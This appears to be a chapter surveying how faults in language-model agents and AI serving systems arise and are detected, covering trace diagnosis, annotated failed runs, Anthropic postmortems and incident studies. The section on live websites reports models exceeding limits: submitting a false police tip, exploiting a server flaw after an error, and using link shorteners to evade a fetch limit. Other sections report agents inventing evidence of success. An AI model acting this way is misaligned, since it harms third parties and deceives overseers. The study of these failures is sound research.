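Even if an agent doesn't notice a fault, an engineer might find it in the system's telemetry, which for an agent is usually a trace, a record of every tool call, model call and message with its timing, status and content. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how well language models can diagnose faults from traces. They injected ten types of fault into five applications, each with several cooperating agents, and collected 25 traces for each type and 25 without a fault. They then removed every sign of the injection and asked five models to rank the likely causes.

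The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with 9% for random guessing. The next table shows how often the right fault was among its top three choices. By random guessing, this would happen about seven times out of 25.

| Injected fault | Evidence in the trace | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Error status | 24 |
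| Message between agents times out | Timeout error | 23 |
| Slow tool | A 15-second delay | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | An unexpected recipient | 10 |
| Slow message between agents | A delay, often hidden by other work | 7 |
| Corrupted tool output | Content that differs from a normal run | 4 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | An unexpected tool | 3 |
| Repeated tool call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
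| Context overflow | An unusually long output | 0 |
| Bypassed guardrail | Approval of a request that breaks the rules | 1 |

(A guardrail is a check that blocks forbidden requests.) The model did well on the two faults with an explicit error and poorly on nearly all the other faults. It correctly identified 22 of the 25 traces without a fault as fault-free, so it was not reporting faults indiscriminately.

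Some of these misses are due more to the model than to the trace. A few lines of code could count three identical calls, for example, though Zhang and colleagues did not test a rule-based detector. Corrupted outputs and bypassed guardrails are harder to detect, because recognizing them requires knowing the correct value or the policy. When the researchers also supplied a fault-free trace of the same task, Qwen3-14B's detection rate rose by 55 points for context overflows and 35 points for slow tools. The extra trace did not help any of the models they tested this way find bypassed guardrails, and it made them slightly worse at finding corrupted outputs.

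It can be hard to tell how much of a slowdown an injected delay caused. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system whose agents write software together. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. A few very long runs must account for much of the average increase, and some of them might have been long without the delay.

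Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor in which a second model could review the agent's steps and correct it. The monitor began reviewing only after an error had appeared, and in 224 of 324 runs with partial data it never intervened. Code that compared the final answer with the tools' outputs did not help much either, because a sum of the rows the agent received is consistent with those rows even if others are missing.

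Rules can detect a fault reliably when they look for the exact trace it leaves. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that extract information from technical datasheets. The researchers planted failures by withholding tools that the agents were supposed to use, and a detector that checked the trace for those tools caught all 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rules and the planted faults matched by design, so this result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch other failures. It would pass an agent that used its tools on the wrong datasheet. To catch that case, the researchers checked whether the text an agent quoted appeared in the right datasheet. Among runs in which the agent received a decoy datasheet, the check flagged all 11 that had stored a quotation, including five in which the agent had declined to answer.

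## Annotated agent runs: where errors enter and where they show

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers decide what goes wrong and when. To study errors that agents make on their own, they have to work backward from failed runs. They read each run's trajectory (the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and observations) and mark where the error entered, how it spread and where it became visible.

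### Reading a failed run

One example is the run in which the agent renamed its chat account. It took place in a simulated software company that Xu, Song and colleagues built for *The Agent Company* (2024). The company has its own chat server, code repository and file store, and a language model plays the agent's colleagues. The agent was supposed to get the repository's location from Alex Turner, copy the repository and start a server. Wang and colleagues break the run down roughly as follows.

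| Part of the record | In this run |
|---|---|
| Origin | Logged in as an administrator, the agent decides to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex |
| Propagation | It sends its question to a different colleague and then believes that Alex has received it |
| Evidence against the error | Two observations in the log |
| Detection and response | None |
| Symptom | 81 turns of waiting, until the run ends after 22 minutes with nothing copied |

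Neither of the agent's harmful actions raised an error, because the chat program allows an administrator to rename an account and a user to write to any colleague.

Annotators need a rule for choosing the origin of a failure, and studies use different rules. Wang and colleagues choose the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators marked every step at which the agent failed to make progress, then picked, from the causal chain, the earliest such step from which the agent never recovered.

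Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, instead look for a "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have saved the run. For agent *i* and step *t*,

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if the run failed but would have succeeded with the mistake corrected, and 0 otherwise

Later steps may change to fit the correction, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts applied this rule to 184 failed runs, which are now a public dataset called Who&When. The work took them 84 hours, just under half an hour per run. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

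These rules can point to different steps in the same run. If an agent writes a false assumption into its plan at step 3 and acts on it at step 6, an annotator could reasonably choose either step.

### Early errors and unused evidence

Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, where the agents answer questions that require web searches and similar work. Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents, produced 29 of the 88. The other 59 came from teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled for each question.

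In the Who&When runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, or two-thirds of the run, and at most 126 steps later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' own understanding of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed.

Failures most often began with a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information (42%). Fabrication was the next most common origin (26%), in which an agent asserted something it had never observed or passed a made-up value to a tool. In some runs, an agent gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" and the tool reported success. The failure began with a fault in a tool interface or the outside environment in only eight runs, so the kinds of tool faults that researchers inject explain few of these failures.

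In 68 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. The agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 60 others (88% of the 68), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of those runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

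An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of those runs, the flag came from the agent that had made the error or from its orchestrator. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response removed the wrong state completely and only four removed part of it. Typically, the orchestrator detected a loop and chose a different next action but kept the false assumption that had caused it, so the loop returned in another form.

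These figures come from Wang and colleagues' sample, which contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the evidence and fully corrected its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The 88% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents ignore contrary evidence. The absence of complete corrections is also roughly what we would expect when only failed runs are included.

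### How reliable the annotations are

The annotator was a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude, a language model. It read each trajectory and filled in a form with 38 fields, such as the step, the kind of error and what became of the evidence. It rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 failed runs. Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well its answers agree with a person's, and they expect a human check to change some labels for the kind of error.

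Claude marked the origin of the error in each of the 88 Who&When runs without seeing which step the experts had chosen as decisive. The two steps were the same in 40 runs and at most one step apart in 52 (59%). Claude's origin was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and later in 11.

Some of this agreement is chance, since many of the runs are short. In a run of nine steps, the median for CaptainAgent, two steps picked at random are within one step of each other about 31% of the time. Claude's and the experts' choices were that close in 66% of the CaptainAgent runs. For Magentic-One, with a median of 33 steps, the chance rate is about 9% and the actual rate was 45%. The annotations are clearly better than random guesses, but any single one could easily be wrong.

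Other tests of language models gave similar results. The best method Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 found the decisive step in only 14.2% of runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested newer models on another collection, which included 55 failures that agents caused without any injected fault. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified the first faulty turn in 54.5% of those failures.

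Scores can be much higher on injected errors, but they can be misleading. On 311 runs of a game-playing agent, GPT-4.1 found the injected error 58.8% of the time. A simple word-based classifier found it every time because the injection had left recognizable wording in the faulty step. The classifier looked at each step separately, so it could not check one step against another. Xu and Gao also trained small language models on these labels. The models scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, because they had come to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

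### Why restoring an earlier state often fails

Returning to a saved state is a standard remedy for elusive faults. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error entered would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs.

In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. Returning to an earlier state would have left that fault in place, so the agent would have repeated the failure, much as conventional software does when it retries an operation that has a solid fault. In several CaptainAgent runs, for example, the manager gave its team a garbled or different question, so the experts could not have answered the user's question however many times they restarted. In the remaining four runs, the wrong information had already spread to state that the agents shared, and restoring one agent would not have removed it.

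Nobody reran the agents from a restored state, so these counts are judgments. Because language models sample their outputs, some of the 56 runs might have gone differently on a second attempt. But 35 of 95 may be too high a share for agents that act on the outside world, because restoring an agent's memory does not undo its actions there. For example, it would not have changed back the name of the account that the agent in the earlier illustration renamed. That run was not among the 95, all of which took place in sandboxes and had no lasting effect on outside systems.

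### A crash recorded as a wrong answer

One finding in the same data counts against the idea that agents' failures rarely raise errors. While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the orchestrator crash after a content filter rejected one of its requests and returned an error code. The language model's provider ran the filter to block text it classed as unacceptable. After each crash, the harness printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

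A text search that did not depend on Claude's judgment covered all 184 Who&When runs. It found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. The harness supplied an answer in 25 of those 26 runs. The experts who labeled the dataset blamed the orchestrator for four of these 25 failures and other agents, mostly the one that browses the web, for the remaining 21.

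In the 2004 vocabulary, the model service signaled its failure with an error code. The harness received the code but still delivered a wrong answer, which turned a signaled failure into an unsignaled content failure. The dataset then recorded an execution failure as an agent's mistake about the task. A line of code that stopped the run and reported the error would have prevented this.

Of the 95 annotated runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 (24%) with no answer. About 16 runs crashed and ended with an answer supplied by the harness. If the harness had reported those crashes instead, as many as 39 runs (41%) would have ended without an answer.

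The experts' labels may still be partly right. In eight of the annotated runs, Wang and colleagues recorded the crash as a second fault, independent of an earlier one that also contributed to the failure. The agent browsing the web may well have been pursuing a wrong approach when the filter intervened.

Failures at the execution boundary are also common when a small model has to meet a harness's strict output requirements. *MASLab* (2025), which combines many multi-agent methods in one codebase, examined an unusually poor result from the method AgentVerse, which requires a model to list a set number of agents in a certain format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, formatting problems prevented a final answer in 22% of AgentVerse's failures on a set of science questions and 57% of those on a set of mathematics problems.

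### One symptom, several origins

Researchers often describe failed runs by their symptoms. The best-known scheme is MAST, a 2025 taxonomy from the University of California, Berkeley. It lists 14 ways multi-agent systems go wrong, including "step repetition", "task derailment" and "incorrect verification", in which an agent checks a wrong result and approves it. One run can have several of these labels.

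Wang and colleagues assigned MAST labels to the runs whose origins they had already recorded. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 of them, and those 44 had five kinds of origin:

| What had gone wrong before the check | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent made a bad decision | 16 |
| An agent made something up | 16 |
| One agent passed the task or its results on incorrectly | 6 |
| An agent misread or dropped an observation | 4 |
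| The original task description was defective | 2 |

A developer who knows only the label can't tell what the verifier should have checked. The verifier would have needed to check where a fact came from to catch an invented one, and to have the user's original question to catch a garbled task. The other common labels were no more specific. A bad planning decision was among the three most frequent origins for each of the ten labels that applied to at least five runs.

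A symptom can also occur in a successful run. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) labeled successful and failed runs of its own agents with three models. The table shows how often the label "incorrect verification" applied. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of failure were higher for runs with that label.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
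| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% | 4.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 1.9 |

In half of the successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B, an agent wrongly approved something. In the older vocabulary, those were errors that never became failures, perhaps because a later step made them harmless. MAST labels are useful for describing a run, but not for counting or diagnosing failures.

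### When coding errors become visible

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of studying only failures by examining 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of coding agents. The agents combined seven models with three harnesses and worked on 89 tasks in a command-line terminal. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. The reviewers' agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for the timing of errors, though seeing the same draft may have increased it.

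The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble came at a median of about step 16, and roughly 28% of the failed runs never produced one.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository's folder and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed the command had worked. But it was still in the original folder, where it wrote every page of the site. At step 23 it tried to save the work to the repository and got the message "not a git repository". The command at step 2 probably raised no execution error, because when the search finds no repository, the command amounts to moving into the current folder, which is allowed.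 The semantic error at step 2 therefore did not lead to an execution error until 21 steps later.

In 58% of the failed runs, the information needed to avoid the decisive error was available, but the agent overlooked, forgot or misread it. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 33%, and obstacles in the environment for 9%. Wang and colleagues also found that agents left evidence unused, although the agents and tasks were different.

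Because Zhao and colleagues included successful runs, their data also show how much selecting only failed runs matters. Visible signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to the sign in 92% of the successful runs that had one, but in only 37% of such failed runs. These figures imply that agents responded in about 56% of all runs with a sign. About 57% of the runs in which they responded succeeded, compared with 6% of those in which they saw a sign but did not respond.

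That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of responding. In a failed run, a response counted only if it came before the point of no recovery. A successful run has no such point, so its agent had more time to respond.

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and invented evidence for it, and 84% of these inventions began at or after that point. These inventions were unsignaled failures, like the fabricated answers that Kaynar and colleagues counted.

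Zhao and colleagues also had another model read the beginning of a run and judge whether it was already beyond recovery. It recognized 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. The share rose from 3% to 22% for runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, but only from 38% to 42% for environment problems. A reader can recognize a missing program in almost any task but has to know what the user asked for to notice a missed requirement.

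The study leaves out the failures that are easiest to see. Of 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 ended abnormally, mostly because of infrastructure or harness problems, and Zhao and colleagues excluded them because their trajectories were incomplete. If the completed runs outside the sample failed as often as those in it, abnormal endings would make up about a third of all failures. The delays between error and symptom therefore apply only to completed runs.

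### Code that passes its tests

A run can also end with no visible sign of a problem because the tests do not check for it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* tested seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security tasks that involved writing or repairing Python code. Of the 1,030 usable runs, 252 produced code that passed the available tests but that a scanner or scoring rule flagged as risky. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as security failures, or 16.5% of the usable runs.

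In one task, the original code built a command from user input and passed it to the operating system, so an attacker could add their own commands. The agent renamed some variables and limited the input's length but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a defense that an attacker could get around. Each case is an unsignaled content failure by the coding agent, whose job was to deliver secure code. It is also a dormant fault in the program that uses the code, and a hostile input can activate it.

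Of the 115 failures in multi-agent frameworks, 87 began in the planning or design stage, before any code was written. For example, a planning agent divided a task into reading a file and formatting a reply, but left out the requirement that users be able to open files only in a certain folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked that the program worked and approved it. In the confirmed cases, reviewing agents rarely caught the weakness.

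The 16.5% is not an estimate of how often coding agents write insecure code, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. They also reviewed only code that their automatic checks had flagged, so they may have missed other weaknesses. All 170 failures were unsignaled by definition, because the researchers selected runs that had passed their tests.

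The failures also overlapped across frameworks. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced code with the same type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. The frameworks shared a model and nearly identical task descriptions, so it is unclear from the study which of the two caused the overlap. Either way, if a company had compared the results of two of these frameworks on the same task, they would often have agreed on code with the same type of weakness.

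## Incidents in deployed systems

Most of the annotated runs were benchmark tasks with known answers, but a deployed system has none to check against, so a failure is discovered only if a monitor, an employee or a customer detects it. Companies seldom publish enough about such failures for outsiders to trace how a fault led to a failure. One exception is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explains why the company's Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and early September 2025. The cause was three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models, not a fault in the trained weights.

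### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

The first bug began on August 5, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. (A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.) This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The change made an existing fault active up to 20 times as often.

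The second bug came from a wrong setting that went live on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code came back with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug has a longer history. Claude picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. The candidates are spread over many chips, so finding the most probable ones takes time. Anthropic used a faster, approximate routine that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

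In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) had converted some operations to 32 bits, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing the mismatch in precision, which they believed was the root cause. But an approximate routine also returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, a separate fault that the workaround had hidden for months.

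An invented example shows how much damage one missing token can do. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Lyon" 0.02. If the routine drops "Paris", the program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the new probability of "Lyon" is

0.02 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.40

The model's own calculation was right, and the user still has a 40% chance of reading that the capital is Lyon.

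| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted probabilities | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Routing logic that sent some short requests to long-context servers | A wrong setting on TPU servers | A compiler bug affecting the approximate routine |
| Activation | A short request that the router assigned wrongly | Unknown; it happened occasionally | Certain batch sizes and configurations, with the workaround gone |
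| Error | A request on a server configured for other work | A high probability for an unsuitable token | The best token missing from the candidates |
| Failure | A worse answer | Stray foreign characters or broken code | A badly chosen word |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| First fix or rollback | September 4 | September 2 | September 4 |

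In each case the user received an answer in the usual form, so these were unsignaled content failures. They were also inconsistent failures, as the 2004 taxonomy defines them, because some users of the same product got good service while others got bad. Anthropic says this produced confusing and contradictory reports.

The compiler bug was an elusive fault. Its effects changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on. Similarly, one of the faulty training machines that Ma and colleagues studied nearly stopped making errors under close observation. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled the change back there as a precaution.

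The workaround also complicates the usual advice to fix causes rather than symptoms. It was a recovery mechanism that covered two faults, but its designers knew of only one. Removing it after the known fault was repaired was reasonable, but doing so exposed the other fault and made the service worse.

### Why benchmarks missed what users noticed

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers try it by hand, and releases it to a small group of users first. None of these checks revealed the problem. In its postmortem, Anthropic attributed this to noisy evaluations and to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. It didn't explain separately why each bug was missed, but the details suggest a different reason for each.

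For the misrouted requests, the likely reason is dilution. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark when the right server answers and 60% when the wrong one does. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score is

0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 60% = 79.84%

Detecting that fall reliably would take about 980,000 benchmark answers before the change and as many after it, according to the formula for comparing two success rates. At 16%, the score would drop to 76.8%, and about 2,600 answers before and 2,600 after would be enough. Both estimates hold only if the benchmark questions pass through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch problems like this one, which suggests that it was not doing so before.

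The problem affected users unevenly because the routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a message, the same server would probably answer the follow-ups, so one person could get worse answers for a whole conversation while another got none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

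The corrupted probabilities probably went undetected because of how benchmarks are scored. A program that checks only the final number in a mathematics answer will give full marks to a solution with a Thai greeting in the middle, though a human reader would notice the greeting. The broken code was even easier to catch because it would raise an execution error when run, though in the user's software rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

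The compiler bug depended on batch size, which changes with a server's load. A benchmark run under steady conditions may never produce the batch sizes that activate the fault, but traffic from millions of users produces nearly all of them.

User complaints did not reveal the fault especially quickly, though. The first ones came in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August because it could not at first distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. People complain about a model's quality even when nothing has changed, so a few reports are weak evidence of a fault. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change. Privacy rules made the search harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. Without figures for complaints in an ordinary month, outsiders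 can't work out how well complaints detected faults or how many false alarms they raised.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), attributes similar complaints to a different cause, three changes to the Claude Code harness that made its answers worse. The API, through which other companies' software sends requests directly to the models, worked normally, so a benchmark that called the models through it would not have detected the faults.

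| Change | In effect | Evidence before release | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks | Users said they preferred better answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code reviews and several kinds of test | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn |
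| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of testing with no fall in the chosen evaluations | A 3% drop on one evaluation in a broader set |

The second change fits the classical chain best. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its previous edits are available at each turn. Engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. The code deleted it again on every later turn. The fault was in that code, and more than an hour of inactivity activated it. The error was the missing reasoning in the context, and the failure was that the agent repeated itself, forgot things and made odd tool choices.

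According to Anthropic, this change got past multiple human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and employees' own use of the product. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which most tests would not include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it, one of them by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Claude Code's requests were all well formed, because a conversation is still valid with some reasoning removed.

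The bug also caused cache misses. Servers cache recent conversations to avoid processing the same text again, but because the bug deleted reasoning at every turn, new requests no longer matched the cached ones. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints from users that their usage limits were running out too fast. Ordinary monitoring can detect a sudden rise in cache misses without judging any answers. The rise would not have shown that the agent had become forgetful, but it could have led an engineer to the right code.

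Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the original code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise on sound changes.

The instruction to write less was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final responses under 100. Anthropic found the 3% drop only after the release, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more evaluations. If the drop means three percentage points from a score of 90%, establishing it takes about 1,770 runs of each version, as calculated earlier. In a large set of evaluations, a few scores will also fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but the postmortem does not give the number of runs.

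The lower reasoning default is harder to call a fault. The code did what its designers intended, and the product displayed a notice about the change. Anthropic calls it "the wrong tradeoff". In the 2004 vocabulary, that is a specification fault, because the designers misjudged what their users wanted. Any single answer written with less reasoning may still have been acceptable, in which case quality declined without a definite list of failures.

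In both episodes, users saw quality go up and down for no clear reason, although the errors were in token probabilities and server assignments in 2025 and mostly in the context in 2026. A language model that has lost half of its earlier reasoning still generates an answer from the rest, so even an ordinary bug in the code around it can result in a slightly worse answer.

### Valid requests to real websites

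An agent's wrong output can also be an action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on live websites that it should not have taken. These happened during tests and employees' own work, not during customer use, but the websites belonged to third parties, including federal, state and local agencies in the United States.

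In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and went on to say that the sender remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe any suspect.

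Claude submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website without causing an execution error. The message was text, as the form required, the name and contact fields were optional, and the website stored the submission. Police later found it in the site's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The only failure was in the message's meaning, since a tip is supposed to come from a person who saw something.

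The most plausible fault is an omission in the instructions. The Pulse of NH reports that Anthropic had barred Claude from signing in to sites, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details and making destructive submissions, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The tip page activated this fault. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the error was that Claude mistook a real form for a practice one.

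For the police, the false tip was an external fault. It never became a failure of their service because the site had marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. The spam marking did not alert Anthropic, which discovered the submission 72 days later, on September 28, and informed the police on October 7. The department called the delay unacceptable, while Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal.

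Two other cases also involved forms. In one, Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the other, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In both cases, the agent was wrong about the state of the website, and the website could not detect the error.

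In the remaining cases, a restriction or an error message did stop the agent at first. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands that completed the calculation. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit in the tool that fetches web pages, which Anthropic had imposed partly to block attacks. Anthropic calls this behavior "persistence". The checks worked, but the agents treated them as obstacles. Signaling an error helps only if the recipient responds properly, and an agent that has learned to finish tasks may look for another route when it ought to stop. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

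### An error page retold as industry news

The record that Wu kept of one personal-assistant system traces how an execution error can become a false report. The system ran on a single Mac with about 40 scheduled jobs, and it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its rules and settings. Every night, one job summarized the user's notes and looked for themes across them. One night it failed as follows:

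1. A note contained an invalid character, which made a program stop partway through writing a request to a language model.
2. The server received the truncated request and rejected it with an error code.
3. A logging function wrote the error message to the output channel that the calling script read as data.
4. The script stored the error messages in place of the summaries.
5. A second call to a language model, with instructions to find themes, turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

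The user received the analysis as a routine digest, although the original failure had raised an error in step 1 and another in step 2. The surrounding code turned a signaled failure into an unsignaled one, as in the Magentic-One runs where the harness printed an answer after a crash. The most important repair was a one-line change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

Wu calls this type of failure fail-plausible. In another example, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were part of the conversation. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model said that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change the computer's security settings. In a third, the model was given a list of papers related to the user's project and falsely announced that the project had been publicly released. Wu argues that the models continued fluently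 from the text they were given, as one would expect from their training. On this view, the fault is in whatever put error messages, alerts or unlabeled background material into the context.

A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, sometimes after a remark as vague as "this digest looks shallow". Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, and this continued to find more than the automated checks did. Unit tests discovered almost none of the recorded failures, but that means little because the record excluded any bug that a test had caught.

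The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and neither the shortest nor the longest involved an invented report. The 13-hour failure began when the agent wrote a note to itself in a file whose name the software handled specially. The note switched on a mode in which the model replied with a short code, and another component removed that code from every message, so the user got no replies. In the 60-day failure, a backup kept failing because the operating system had denied scheduled jobs access to the external disk. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools that Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and their empty output was recorded as normal.

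For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. Wu discovered this through a small fault-injection experiment, deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught. A review of the first 15 incidents found that the checks in place at the time would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two, while the checks added afterward would stop 13 from recurring. The owner and an AI assistant built the checks and also classified the incidents, without independent annotators. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner.

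### How selection shapes the share of silent incidents

Broader collections of incidents differ widely on how common silent ones are. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 50 incidents, of which 36 come from verifiable public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and companies' postmortems. The other 14 are synthetic composites. The paper counts an incident as silent if people found it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. By this definition, 53% of the public incidents and 52% of all 50 were silent.

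Bajaj defines a system as having evaluation blindness when it is failing but its measurements are indistinguishable from those of a working system. One example is the Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger about a refund policy that did not exist. No part of the system compared the chatbot's statements with the airline's actual policy. Bajaj calls such blindness incidental if a suitable check was possible but missing, and structural if no available measurement could have revealed the failure.

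The distinction between the two depends on which information counts as available. Bajaj cites a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, as a structural case. One line of code used an average over a whole sequence instead of a separate value for each token, so the gradients were wrong, yet the loss fell normally. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a specification published by DeepSeek. No measurement taken during training would have shown the mistake, but the specification was available the whole time.

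Part of the 53% comes from how the categories are defined, because one of Bajaj's six classes of failure is silent by definition and the overall share depends on how many incidents fall into it. The paper's abstract gives this class as operational failures, but its main text gives it as evaluation failures. Another of the paper's opening examples is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. Horizon was conventional software, so it shows how long a wrong output can go unchallenged but is not evidence about learned components.

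*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025 that affected the servers running language models and other AI models for customers. Every incident has an HTTP error code, the number a web server returns when a request fails. In 115 cases (74%) the code was 500, a general server error, and most of the others were timeouts or signs of an unavailable service. Automatic monitoring detected 115 incidents, coincidentally the same number, before any customer reported them.

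Failures of the inference engine, the program that runs the model, were the root cause of 94 incidents, most of them timeouts or shortages of memory and other resources. Wrong output caused by a configuration mistake accounts for only about five. Even wrong output of this kind could lead to an error. In one case that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, speech models under heavy load sometimes produced malformed sequences that the receiving programs could not parse.

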